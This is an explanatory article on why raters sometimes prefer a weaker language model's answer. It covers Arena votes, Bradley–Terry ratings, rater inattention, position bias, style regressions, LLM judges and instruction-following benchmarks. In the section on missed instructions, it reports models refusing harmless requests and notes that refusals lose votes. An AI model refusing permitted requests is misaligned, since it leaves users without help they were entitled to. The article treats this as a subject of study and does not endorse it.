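# Why human raters sometimes prefer a weaker language model's response

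## What it means to prefer a weaker model's answer

A large language model is a program that writes answers to people's requests, or prompts. A common way to compare two models is to give both the same prompt and ask a person, called a rater, which answer is better. The rater may be a paid crowd worker, an expert in the subject or an ordinary user. Raters sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 646,299 votes in which members of the public chose between two anonymous answers. The higher-rated model won 66.7% of the votes, and the lower-rated model won the other third.

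An inversion is a vote for the weaker model's answer. The term implies no judgement of the rater, who may have been careless or had excellent reasons.

### How raters compare two answers

The votes that Chen and colleagues studied come from Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear only after the vote, and votes cast while the names are visible do not count towards the ranking. This stops raters from favouring a model because of its reputation.

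Many comparisons end without a winner. In the records Chen and colleagues analysed, from May 2023 to August 2024, voters chose one answer 63.9% of the time, called a tie 19.0% of the time and rejected both answers 17.1% of the time. Published win rates usually leave out ties and rejections, so an inversion rate of one third among decisive votes is about a fifth of all votes.

A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses and a label marking which response the rater preferred. Arena turns its labels into a leaderboard. Developers collect the same kind of label for training, either from annotators they hire or from their own customers. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two answers to one question and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) calls this feature comparison mode. Developers then use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses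 as raters would, or they tune the language model on the pairs directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Either way, training on an inversion pushes the new model towards the weaker model's answer. Whether that does good or harm depends on why the rater chose that answer.

In the standard training setup, both responses come from the same model, so neither comes from a weaker one. Raters can prefer a weaker model's answer only when a dataset mixes answers from different models, as Arena's does and as Cai and Li recommend for user feedback.

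### Three meanings of "stronger"

People who call one model stronger than another may mean that it is larger, meaning it has more parameters, the values adjusted during training (a model labelled "8B" has eight billion). They may instead mean that it scores higher on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers or written marking criteria. Or they may mean that it gave the better answer to a particular prompt.

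People can prefer a smaller model to a much larger one. Arena's (2026) text ranking of 22 November 2026 is based on 9.24 million votes for 427 models. Google's Gemma 3 12B ranks 244th, eight places above Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than thirty times as many parameters. Gemma is the newer model, and much of what makes a model pleasant to use comes from how its developers trained it.

Benchmarks and votes can also disagree, partly because they cover different work. Arena's text ranking covers everyday chat. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, includes a test of professional reasoning over 100 PDF documents, which gives credit for a task only when the answer meets every criterion that experts wrote for it. On the firm's overall index in September 2026, which the newsletter The Code archived, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48,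 both at their highest effort setting. In November, their Arena scores were 1,502 and 1,498, a gap so small that voters were choosing between them almost evenly. Someone who measures strength by the index will count nearly half of those votes as inversions.

Size, benchmark scores and leaderboard ratings describe a model in general, but a rater judges one answer, and a model that is better on average sometimes writes the worse answer. The statement "raters preferred the weaker model" therefore means little unless it specifies how weakness was measured.

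### The Bradley–Terry formula

Leaderboards usually convert votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each model a single strength score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the probability that a rater prefers model A to model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. To find how often raters should prefer the lower-ranked model, make D negative. At a gap of 100 points, 10^(100/400) is about 1.78, and 1/(1 + 1.78) is 36%. At 200 points the power of ten comes to 3.16 and the probability to 24%. Even at 400 points the weaker model should still win about one decisive vote in eleven.

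Those gaps are large by the standards of a current leaderboard. In November 2026, only 25 points separated first place on Arena from eighth, so by the formula the eighth-placed model should win 46% of the votes between them. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, a small and very cheap model, was 222 points below the leader and should still win 22% of the votes against it.

LMArena's open-source *Arena-Rank* code computes these ratings, and the site can add terms for length and formatting to hold style constant. Giving each model a single score requires the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain of models. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the odds of A being preferred over C must be 1.78 × 1.78, or about 3.16 to one, whether or not anyone has compared A with C.

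Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Choice theory offers an explanation. Such models share most of their habits, so a rater compares them on the few details where they differ, and the better model's advantage tends to show in those details. Voters were also more likely to pick no winner, doing so in 43% of votes between sizes of one model generation and 35% of votes between unrelated models. The correction is modest and hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, but the formula somewhat overstates inversions between a model and its own smaller or older version, often the comparison a developer cares about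 most.

A more basic limit is that the ratings are calculated from the votes, so a 100-point gap and a 36% inversion rate are nearly the same fact. The formula doesn't explain why the 36% voted as they did.

### Win rates between larger and smaller models

The table below compares model size with preference, and the judges differ from row to row. Bakshi and colleagues counted public votes. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports a blind human ranking of answers to 50 prompts, comparing an 8B model tuned to reason before replying with a standard 70B model. For their figures, Cai and Li used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, instead of human raters. They sampled 20,000 prompts, generated answers with four small models, and scored every answer with the reward model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which one model's answer scored higher. Their rows here use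 prompts from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset.

| Larger model | Smaller model | Smaller model preferred | Who or what judged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned to reason first | at least 60% | people, 50 prompts | *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 35.3% | Arena voters, 7,797 decisive votes | Bakshi and colleagues |
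| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Qwen2.5 7B | 72% | reward model | Cai and Li |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 21% | reward model | Cai and Li |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Llama 3.2 1B | 20% | reward model | Cai and Li |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | 7% | reward model | Cai and Li |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4% | reward model | Cai and Li |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2% | reward model | Cai and Li |

When two models come from the same family and one is fourteen times the size of the other, the reward model almost never gives the smaller one a higher score. Between 7B and 8B, size does not predict which model scores higher, and the 7B model wins easily. The 8B model in that row had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers.

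The low percentages come from a reward model, which applies one fixed scoring rule to all 20,000 prompts and never clicks at random. People vary in their standards and patience, so these percentages don't show how often they would choose the small models.

### Four causes of an inversion

Sometimes the weaker model's answer is simply better for the request. The 70B model in the table's first row did worse with raters because it wrote so little. When asked for places to visit, it gave a plain list with six to eight words on each, while the 8B models gave plenty of detail. Its answer was less useful, but nothing here suggests that it knew less about travel. On some questions, such as those in mathematics, raters preferred the short answers. The 60% figure deserves little weight, since 30 wins out of 50 prompts could easily be luck, but the description of what went wrong is informative.

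In other comparisons the two answers are about equally good, and taste decides. Taste can be a passing whim or a settled preference, and pairwise votes do not distinguish the two. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of people rank the models from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In a second population, ten equal groups have ten different rankings, and everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. Every pairwise result is the same in both populations, and so is the Bradley–Terry ranking, with *a* first and *f* last. Yet the 40% in the first population will choose *f* over *a* every time, which is the right choice by their own standards.

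Raters also make mistakes, or let something irrelevant sway them. Early evidence came from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, who found that crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded sure of itself. Plain inattention has a similar effect on the totals. Cai and Li model it by giving each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1. If careful raters would prefer the stronger model with probability p, this user does so with probability

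1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

A user with η = 1 judges carefully, and one with η = 0 chooses at random. The reward model gives p = 0.98 for the 7B and 0.5B Qwen models. At that p, a user with η = 0.5 would pick the stronger model only 74% of the time, and the inversion rate would rise from 2% to 26% with no change in either model. Cai and Li also point out that a fully attentive user who faces a pair with p = 0.6 and a mostly inattentive user (η = 0.2) who faces a pair with p = 1 both choose the stronger model 60% of the time. An analyst cannot tell from the rate alone which of these users cast the votes.

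The last possibility is that the rater judged well and the measure of quality is wrong. Parameter count was a poor guide to strength for the 7B and 8B models above. A benchmark of document analysis may be a poor guide to which model explains a recipe better. Individual answers can also be misgraded, because an answer key contains an error or an automatic check rejects code that does what the prompt asked. In each case, the rater is wrongly recorded as preferring the worse answer.

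### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how these causes add up. Suppose both models are right on 48% of prompts, both are wrong on 12%, only the stronger is right on 32%, and only the weaker is right on 8%. The stronger model then answers 80% of prompts correctly and the weaker one 56%. Suppose also that raters split evenly on the 60% of prompts where both models are right or both are wrong, and pick the correct answer 85% of the time on the rest.

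| Which model is right | Share of prompts | Raters who choose the weaker model | Contribution to its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 60% | 50% | 30.0 points |
| Only the weaker | 8% | 85% | 6.8 points |
| Only the stronger | 32% | 15% | 4.8 points |
| All prompts | 100% | | 41.6 points |

The weaker model wins 41.6% of comparisons. Rater mistakes account for only 4.8 of those percentage points, or about one win in nine, and flawless raters would still prefer the weaker model 38% of the time. A 41.6% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 59 Elo points, which seems small for two models whose accuracy differs by 24 percentage points. A developer who discarded all the weaker model's wins as errors would remove the 4.8 points of mistakes, but would also lose 6.8 points of correct judgements and 30 points of genuine indifference.

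This result depends heavily on the assumption that the undecided 60% split evenly, which is generous. If the weaker model had a more appealing manner and raters chose it in 64% of those comparisons, the two models would tie at 50% overall without any improvement in the weaker model's accuracy.

A faulty answer key also distorts the calculation. In the even-split example, the key credits only the stronger model on 32 percentage points of the prompts. If the key is wrong on 8 of those points, and only the weaker model is right there, raters of the same skill will choose the weaker model on 85% of the prompts in those 8 points, which adds 6.8 points to its win rate. They will also choose it on 15% of the prompts in the other 24 points, which adds 3.6. Its overall win rate rises to 47.2%. An analyst who trusts the key will attribute all 10.4 points to rater error, although 6.8 of them come from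 raters who chose the correct answer.

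## How studies find out why a response won

A vote shows which answer a rater chose, but not why. Researchers use five methods to learn whether a weaker model won because of better content, attractive formatting or a rater's mistake. They ask raters to explain their choices, change one trait of an answer to see whether the votes change, fit a regression to existing votes, use software to search for traits that predict votes, or compare each choice with a verifiable answer.

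### Stated reasons

After choosing a response, a rater writes a short reason or ticks a tag such as "more accurate". *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in raters' reasons from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. Words about factual accuracy appeared in 25.1% of the records, words about directness in 14.2% and words about tone in 3.6%. The same count gave 25.5% for tone in a survey from PRISM, in which people described what they want from AI in general. People apparently mention different qualities when describing an ideal assistant than when explaining a particular choice.

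Raters' written reasons can reveal things that nobody thought to measure, such as an error only a specialist would spot. But people don't always know why they made a choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position.

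Wu ran a related test on AI answers. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of responses and then justified each choice on a second page. On four trials per person, that page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". After unnoticed swaps, people wrote justifications as long as those for their real choices and spent as much time on them.

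The experiment shows that people can write a plausible reason for a choice they never made, but not that their reasons for real choices are false. The second page showed only one response, the texts were unfamiliar, and many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that raters often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the context suggests, in which case they have no earlier reason to report.

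### Controlled edits

An experimenter can change one trait of a response and hold the rest fixed. If the votes shift, that trait caused the shift, and the experimenter doesn't need to ask raters for their reasons.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested LLM judges, language models used in place of human raters. They took pairs of answers to open-ended questions from MT-Bench and had a model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges then switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time.

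Editing a response to change only one trait is difficult. The "wordier" edit also made the vocabulary harder, and o3-mini, the model that did the rewriting, was newer than the models that wrote the original answers, so it may have improved some of them. Even an edit that changes only one trait shows only how that trait can affect votes. How often it decides ordinary votes depends on how often real answers differ in it.

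### Position bias

Position bias is a rater's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The standard test shows each pair of answers twice, once in each order, without changing their wording. A rater who picks the first answer shown both times has picked two different answers, so the choices must have depended on position.

Most of the evidence on position bias concerns LLM judges, and the bias varies in size and direction. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), judges favored the second answer instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 61.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that order decided from 8% to 84%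 of a language model's choices, with a median of 40%.

Position bias looks smaller in people. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response, but noted that stronger models might have written more of the second responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, could separate these explanations because their raters both compared answers in pairs and scored each answer on its own, with no first or second slot. The raters preferred the first answer in 43% of comparisons and the second in 37%. When they scored answers individually, they gave the top score to 23% of those from the first slot and 16% of those from the second, so the first answers were better. Wedgwood and colleagues report that people chose each slot almost exactly half the time, but the researchers shuffled the order after people voted,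 so that figure doesn't measure human position bias.

Random ordering keeps position bias from favouring either model, but the bias still adds inversions, just as inattention does. Suppose the stronger model would win 75% of votes if raters judged only content. If position instead decides one vote in five, inversions rise from 25% to 30% with random ordering, and to 40% if the weaker model's answer is always in the favoured position.

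### Regression on observed votes

Developers already hold millions of votes, and a regression can extract information from them without a new experiment. The usual form adds one term to the Bradley–Terry model:

logit P(A preferred) = strength of A − strength of B + g·z

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, one unit of strength equals about 174 Elo points. The variable z measures a difference in style between the two answers, and the coefficient g measures how strongly votes follow that difference. For length, z can be the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, which keeps z between −1 and 1.

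In a hypothetical example, model A is stronger than model B by 0.4, g is 1, and A writes 200 tokens (word fragments) while B writes 600.

- The length term is z = (200 − 600)/800 = −0.5.
- The logit is 0.4 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.1.
- The probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^0.1), or 47.5%.

Raters therefore prefer the weaker model, B, 52.5% of the time. If the two answers had been equally long, z would have been zero and B would have won only 40.1% of the time.

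To estimate g, an analyst needs votes in which the length difference varies. If A always wrote 200 tokens and B always wrote 600, the analyst could estimate only the total of −0.1 from votes between them. That total could come from a lead of 0.4 for A with g = 1, a lead of 0.9 with g = 2, or A being weaker by 0.1 and length having no effect. Votes on prompts where B was brief, or votes involving other models, would help distinguish these possibilities.

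### Is a style coefficient a bias?

g does not necessarily measure the raters' prejudice in favour of long answers. Wedgwood and colleagues call length a superficial property and hold it constant when they estimate the effect of other traits. Arena's optional style adjustment works similarly.

A longer answer often contains more information. The 8B models' travel answers, for example, were longer than the 70B model's bare list and also more useful. If a regression includes length but no measure of usefulness, its estimate of length's effect will include the value of the extra information. *PRIMEAPE* warns that length and content vary together in its own results, so its figures do not isolate an effect of verbosity.

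In the invented case, A's real lead in quality is 0.4 − 0.5c, where c is the share of the length effect that comes from useful content. If c is 0, A is better by 0.4 and B won its majority because of a bias. If c is 0.8, the two models are equally good. If c is 1, B is better by 0.1, and the raters who chose it were right. The votes, the coefficient and the 52.5% are the same in all three cases.

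Style control is still useful for the narrower question of how two models would compare if they wrote in the same style. A developer who can shorten a model's answers with one line of instructions has good reason to ask that. A user who reads the answers unchanged may care more about the uncorrected result. To find out whether g reflects bias, a researcher needs evidence beyond the votes, such as an experiment that pads answers without adding information, or a separate measure of content.

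Other coefficients are just as easy to misread. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values. Raters were marking down irrelevant material, not showing hostility to the environment. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, and 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

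Some raters' preferences can also be the opposite of the average. In the same dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 48 points, yet the researchers estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. A style correction based on the average would be in the wrong direction for those raters.

### A regression on nine qualities

A regression can also use measures of content. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Most of the labels come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where members write the answers, so the dataset is better evidence about what people like in explanations than about contests between strong and weak models.

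The team used automatic tools to score each answer in a sample of about 5,000 pairs on nine rubrics, then fitted a logistic regression to the score differences within each pair. The regression predicted the human choice with 0.68 accuracy on pairs it had not seen. Three LLM judges that read the full answers were 0.68 to 0.69 accurate on the same task, with GPT-4o the highest. A one-percentage-point difference could easily be chance in a test of this size. The judges are also no longer current models.

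| Rubric | Weight in the regression |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

Jahan and colleagues suggest that the weight on relevance in the last row is negative because long-winded answers scored high on relevance but lost the vote. There may also be a statistical reason. Relevant answers tend to be complete and coherent too, so the weight measures only what relevance adds among answers that are equally complete and coherent. That effect can be positive or negative, even if people like relevant answers.

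The low weight on factuality could mean that raters paid little attention to facts, but an unreliable fact-checking tool would also push the weight towards zero. Hosking and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 when they regressed crowd workers' overall scores on the errors that annotators had marked. Refusals counted most, while factual errors and inconsistencies counted much less. Because people marked the errors in that study, a weak automatic tool cannot explain its result, although annotators overlooking errors could.

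The regression and the LLM judges may choose for different reasons even though their accuracy is similar. In 248 of the 419 cases where GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice, it picked the longer answer. Coin tosses would score 0.50, so an accuracy of 0.68 does not mean that nine rubrics explain two thirds of human preferences.

### Automatic discovery of traits

The regressions above can only test traits that a researcher thought of. Movva and colleagues generated candidate traits automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses a long list of numbers as a few active features. Researchers mostly use these networks to split a language model's internal activity into separate features, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into a reward model. Movva and colleagues applied theirs to the preference data itself.

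Researchers in one study first converted each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracted one response's list from the other's. An autoencoder then summarised each difference with 32 possible features, of which about four were active in each pair. For each feature, a language model read five pairs in which it was strongly active and described what set the responses apart. A second model checked that description on 300 further pairs. Finally, the researchers regressed the human votes on each feature, holding the difference in word count constant.

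Preferences across seven datasets depended heavily on the setting, although structured, direct answers did well in almost all of them. On Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's predicted win rate by 19 points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. Raters in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, tended to prefer refusals and marked down answers that complied with violent or illegal requests. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

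The features also matched many of the reasons raters gave. In 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, 60.4% of the written explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The autoencoder had no access to those explanations. The two methods agree well above chance, so raters' stated reasons cannot be entirely invented, despite what Wu's participants did when the page misled them.

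The features miss something that moves raters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, they predicted votes with a score of 0.672, while a reward model trained on the same votes reached 0.766. Features can also only describe ways in which the responses differ. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and its features concern tone and refusal. Community Alignment had one model write four deliberately different answers, and its features concern topics and values. Because the effects are correlations, Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that any feature causes a preference, though they add that a model trained on the votes may learn it anyway.

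A rival method, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, prompts a language model to propose written principles that would reproduce the raters' choices. Across five datasets, Movva and colleagues found that 43 of their 50 leading features were statistically significant predictors of votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles the language model proposed. The principles tended to be broader, such as favouring a direct answer.

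Wedgwood and colleagues used the same kind of autoencoder to compare people with three LLM judges on 27,734 pairs. People tended to vote against answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility, while all three judges favoured such answers. People were also about six points more willing than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reward an answer that fulfilled a harmful request. The judges agreed with people about 70% of the time and with one another about 82%. On academic and legal advice from Reddit, agreement between people and GPT-5.1 fell to about 30%. This is well below the 50% expected by chance, so either the voters' preferences were nearly the opposite of the judge's or something is wrong with the labels. Until this is resolved, the finding that Reddit voters prefer shorter and less formal academic advice than GPT-5.1 does remains tentative.

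### Comparison with a checkable answer

When a prompt has an answer that a person or a program can verify, an analyst can check whether a rater who preferred the weaker model's response chose a correct answer or a wrong one. None of the other methods can do this directly.

Tripathi and colleagues built such a test for LLM judges. Each prompt combined a question with three format rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. A program checked whether each response obeyed them. The team produced responses that broke one, two or three rules and made only those responses more assertive. They told the judges to assess only the format, so any vote for a faulty response over a compliant one was a mistake.

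An ordinary user may sensibly prefer four good paragraphs to three poor ones, and checking the paragraph count cannot detect that difference in quality. Checks also can't show which answer is better when both pass or both fail, as happened for 60% of prompts in the worked example of the two models with different accuracy. And a check identifies a mistake without explaining it, so Tripathi and colleagues combined theirs with a controlled edit.

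Both autoencoder studies excluded questions with an objectively correct answer, because correctness would dominate those votes and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their finding that formatting matters on Arena therefore does not show how often raters choose a better-formatted answer over a correct one in mathematics.

### Comparing side by side or scoring separately

These methods usually start from pairs of answers, and comparing them side by side may itself influence the result. Raters notice where the two answers differ, and differences in tone or layout are easier to see than differences in accuracy. A rater who scores each answer alone has less reason to notice style.

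There is good evidence for this effect among LLM judges. In the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, rewritten answers flipped 35% of the judges' choices in side-by-side comparisons, but only 9% when the judges scored each answer separately. When two responses obeyed every format rule equally well, the judges gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly.

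Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better judging format depends on the pair of responses. They measured how often LLM judges matched human labels on two datasets. LLMBar-Adversarial contains deceptive pairs, in which one response looks polished but departs from the instruction, and MT-Bench contains pairs of ordinary model answers.

| LLM judge | Deceptive pairs, scored separately | Deceptive pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
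|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Separate scoring is more accurate than direct comparison on the deceptive pairs, though by only two points for GPT-4o, the most accurate judge there. Direct comparison is more accurate on the ordinary pairs, where small differences matter and separate scores are often equal. Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations for wrong choices on the deceptive pairs. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the worse response but chosen that response anyway. When GPT-4o mini analysed each response alone before comparing them, its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 78.1% on the deceptive pairs but fell by three points on the ordinary ones.

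There is less evidence about human raters than about LLM judges. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected separate ratings and direct comparisons of the same answers. The ratings and comparisons disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons, counting cases where the ratings tied but the direct comparison did not. In the examples they examined, people rated dense answers higher when scoring them separately but favoured accuracy when comparing them, the reverse of what the LLM-judge experiments would suggest.

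People notice finer differences when they compare responses directly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The votes alone cannot show whether those preferences came from small differences in substance or from style.

Dsouza and Kovatchev asked the same 33 people to judge 720 pairs of responses at different times, both by scoring each response separately and by choosing between the two directly. A person's scores and direct choice gave the same verdict in 60% of cases and opposite verdicts in 12%, while the rest involved a tie in one format. Two different people agreed 59% of the time when choosing directly and 54% when scoring separately. Changing the format therefore altered the verdict about as often as changing the rater. The researchers found no evidence that direct comparison produces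 better labels.

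## Missed instructions and refusals

A capable model can lose a comparison through an instruction-following lapse, which is a failure to do something the prompt explicitly requested. For example, a user asks for 100 words and gets 300, or asks for typo corrections in a cover letter and gets a new letter. A user who asks whether a medicine is safe with alcohol may get a general description of what the medicine does. In a longer conversation, the model may leave a budget from the first message out of its plan by the fifth. Refusing a harmless request is the most complete lapse, since the user gets nothing they asked for.

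When a stronger model misses an instruction or refuses a request, raters who prefer a weaker model's answer are usually right, because they are judging a single answer and not the model's average performance.

### One prompt and two answers

Suppose a teacher asks for a poster caption explaining why bread goes stale. The caption must have at most 30 words, form a single paragraph and end with a tip for keeping bread fresh. Model A, the stronger of two models by benchmark accuracy, writes:

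> Bread goes stale mostly because its starch changes, not because it dries out. Baking softens the starch. As the loaf cools, the starch slowly forms stiff crystals, and the bread turns hard. A fridge speeds this up, so it's better to freeze any slices you won't eat soon.

Model B writes:

Baking softens the starch in bread. Over the next few days the starch stiffens and the bread turns hard. Freezing bread keeps it fresh.

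Model A's answer is more informative because it corrects the common belief that stale bread has merely dried out and warns against keeping bread in the fridge. But it has 45 words, so the teacher would have to cut a third of it. Model B's answer has 26 words and can go on the poster unchanged. A rater who prefers B has judged the captions correctly, regardless of which model would answer more questions about bread correctly.

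Such cases can account for many of the weaker model's wins even when the stronger model follows instructions more often. Suppose the stronger model follows every instruction in 80% of its answers and the weaker model does so in 70%, independently of each other. Suppose also that raters always choose the compliant answer when there is only one, and otherwise prefer the stronger model 75% of the time. Only the weaker model complies on 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%, of prompts, and it wins all of those. Only the stronger model complies on 24%. The weaker model wins a quarter of the remaining 62%, or another 15.5% of prompts. It therefore wins 29.5% of all prompts, and nearly half of those wins come from prompts where only it followed every instruction.

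### InstructGPT

In the best-known early case of raters preferring a much smaller model, a major reason was that the smaller model was better at following instructions. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was a base model, trained to continue text but not further trained to answer requests. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank model outputs, then tuned GPT-3 on the results. The contractors preferred the tuned model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples that encouraged it to follow instructions.

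The contractors also flagged specific faults. InstructGPT models more often attempted the right task and kept to explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit. On tasks where everything should have come from the supplied text, they invented facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3, so better instruction following was only part of their advantage. Ouyang and colleagues pooled the flags across model sizes, so the flags don't show exactly why the smallest model won.

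The main test also favoured InstructGPT, because the prompts came from customers who were using earlier versions of that model. But raters' preferences were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Chat models now routinely go through this kind of tuning, so two current models seldom differ as much in how readily they attempt a task.

### Why experts reject a model's work

OpenAI later collected detailed reasons from professionals for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from the work of 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. For 220 of its tasks, experts in the occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of finished work and explained their rankings in writing. Comparisons took over an hour on average. The experts' reasons show how capable models fail in practice, though the models' losses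 are not inversions, because their work was compared with a human professional's.

The researchers used software to group those reasons. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they did not fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently failed to supply promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest instruction failures and lost mainly because of formatting.

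People's explanations of their choices can be unreliable, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed. But a missing spreadsheet is easier to verify than a vague impression of quality, and these experts had spent an hour with the material. OpenAI also asked other experts to review the GPT-5 work that had lost. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and usable but weaker than the professional's work in most other cases. In 23% of ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was better. So most of the original rejections stood, but a substantial minority depended on who was judging. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* similarly suggests that graders may weigh accuracy, appearance and usability differently.

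Some of the losses could be fixed with a better prompt. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt telling it to convert its files to images and inspect them eliminated the squares. The prompt also included other formatting advice, and as a whole it raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

Later models did better overall. In a 2026 update to *GDPval*, the top model's work beat or tied the professional's in about 74% of comparisons. Across the models, failure to follow instructions was still the most common reason for losing.

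### How often recent models break constraints

Stricter tests use constraints that a program can check. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models conversations of four to ten user turns containing up to three constraints, such as using certain keywords a set number of times. A model passed only if its final answer met all of them. Model A's bread caption would fail this test because it met only two of its three constraints.

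The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once in eight attempts, so every task was solvable. Most models passed about a third as often with three constraints as with one. Qwen3.6 27B, a fairly small open model running without a separate reasoning step, matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, which both used one.

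These results show that a model's general standing doesn't reliably predict whether it will follow a particular instruction. They don't give the failure rate for everyday requests, which rarely specify how often a word must appear, and the test didn't include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1.

*LIFT* (2026) reports that models with similar average scores fail on different types of constraint, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 falling behind on lists and tables. In *IFHierBench* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash met 68% to 90% of text-length constraints, while the other four models met 24% to 32%. When a prompt has a strict word limit, this difference may matter more to a rater than a few points of benchmark accuracy.

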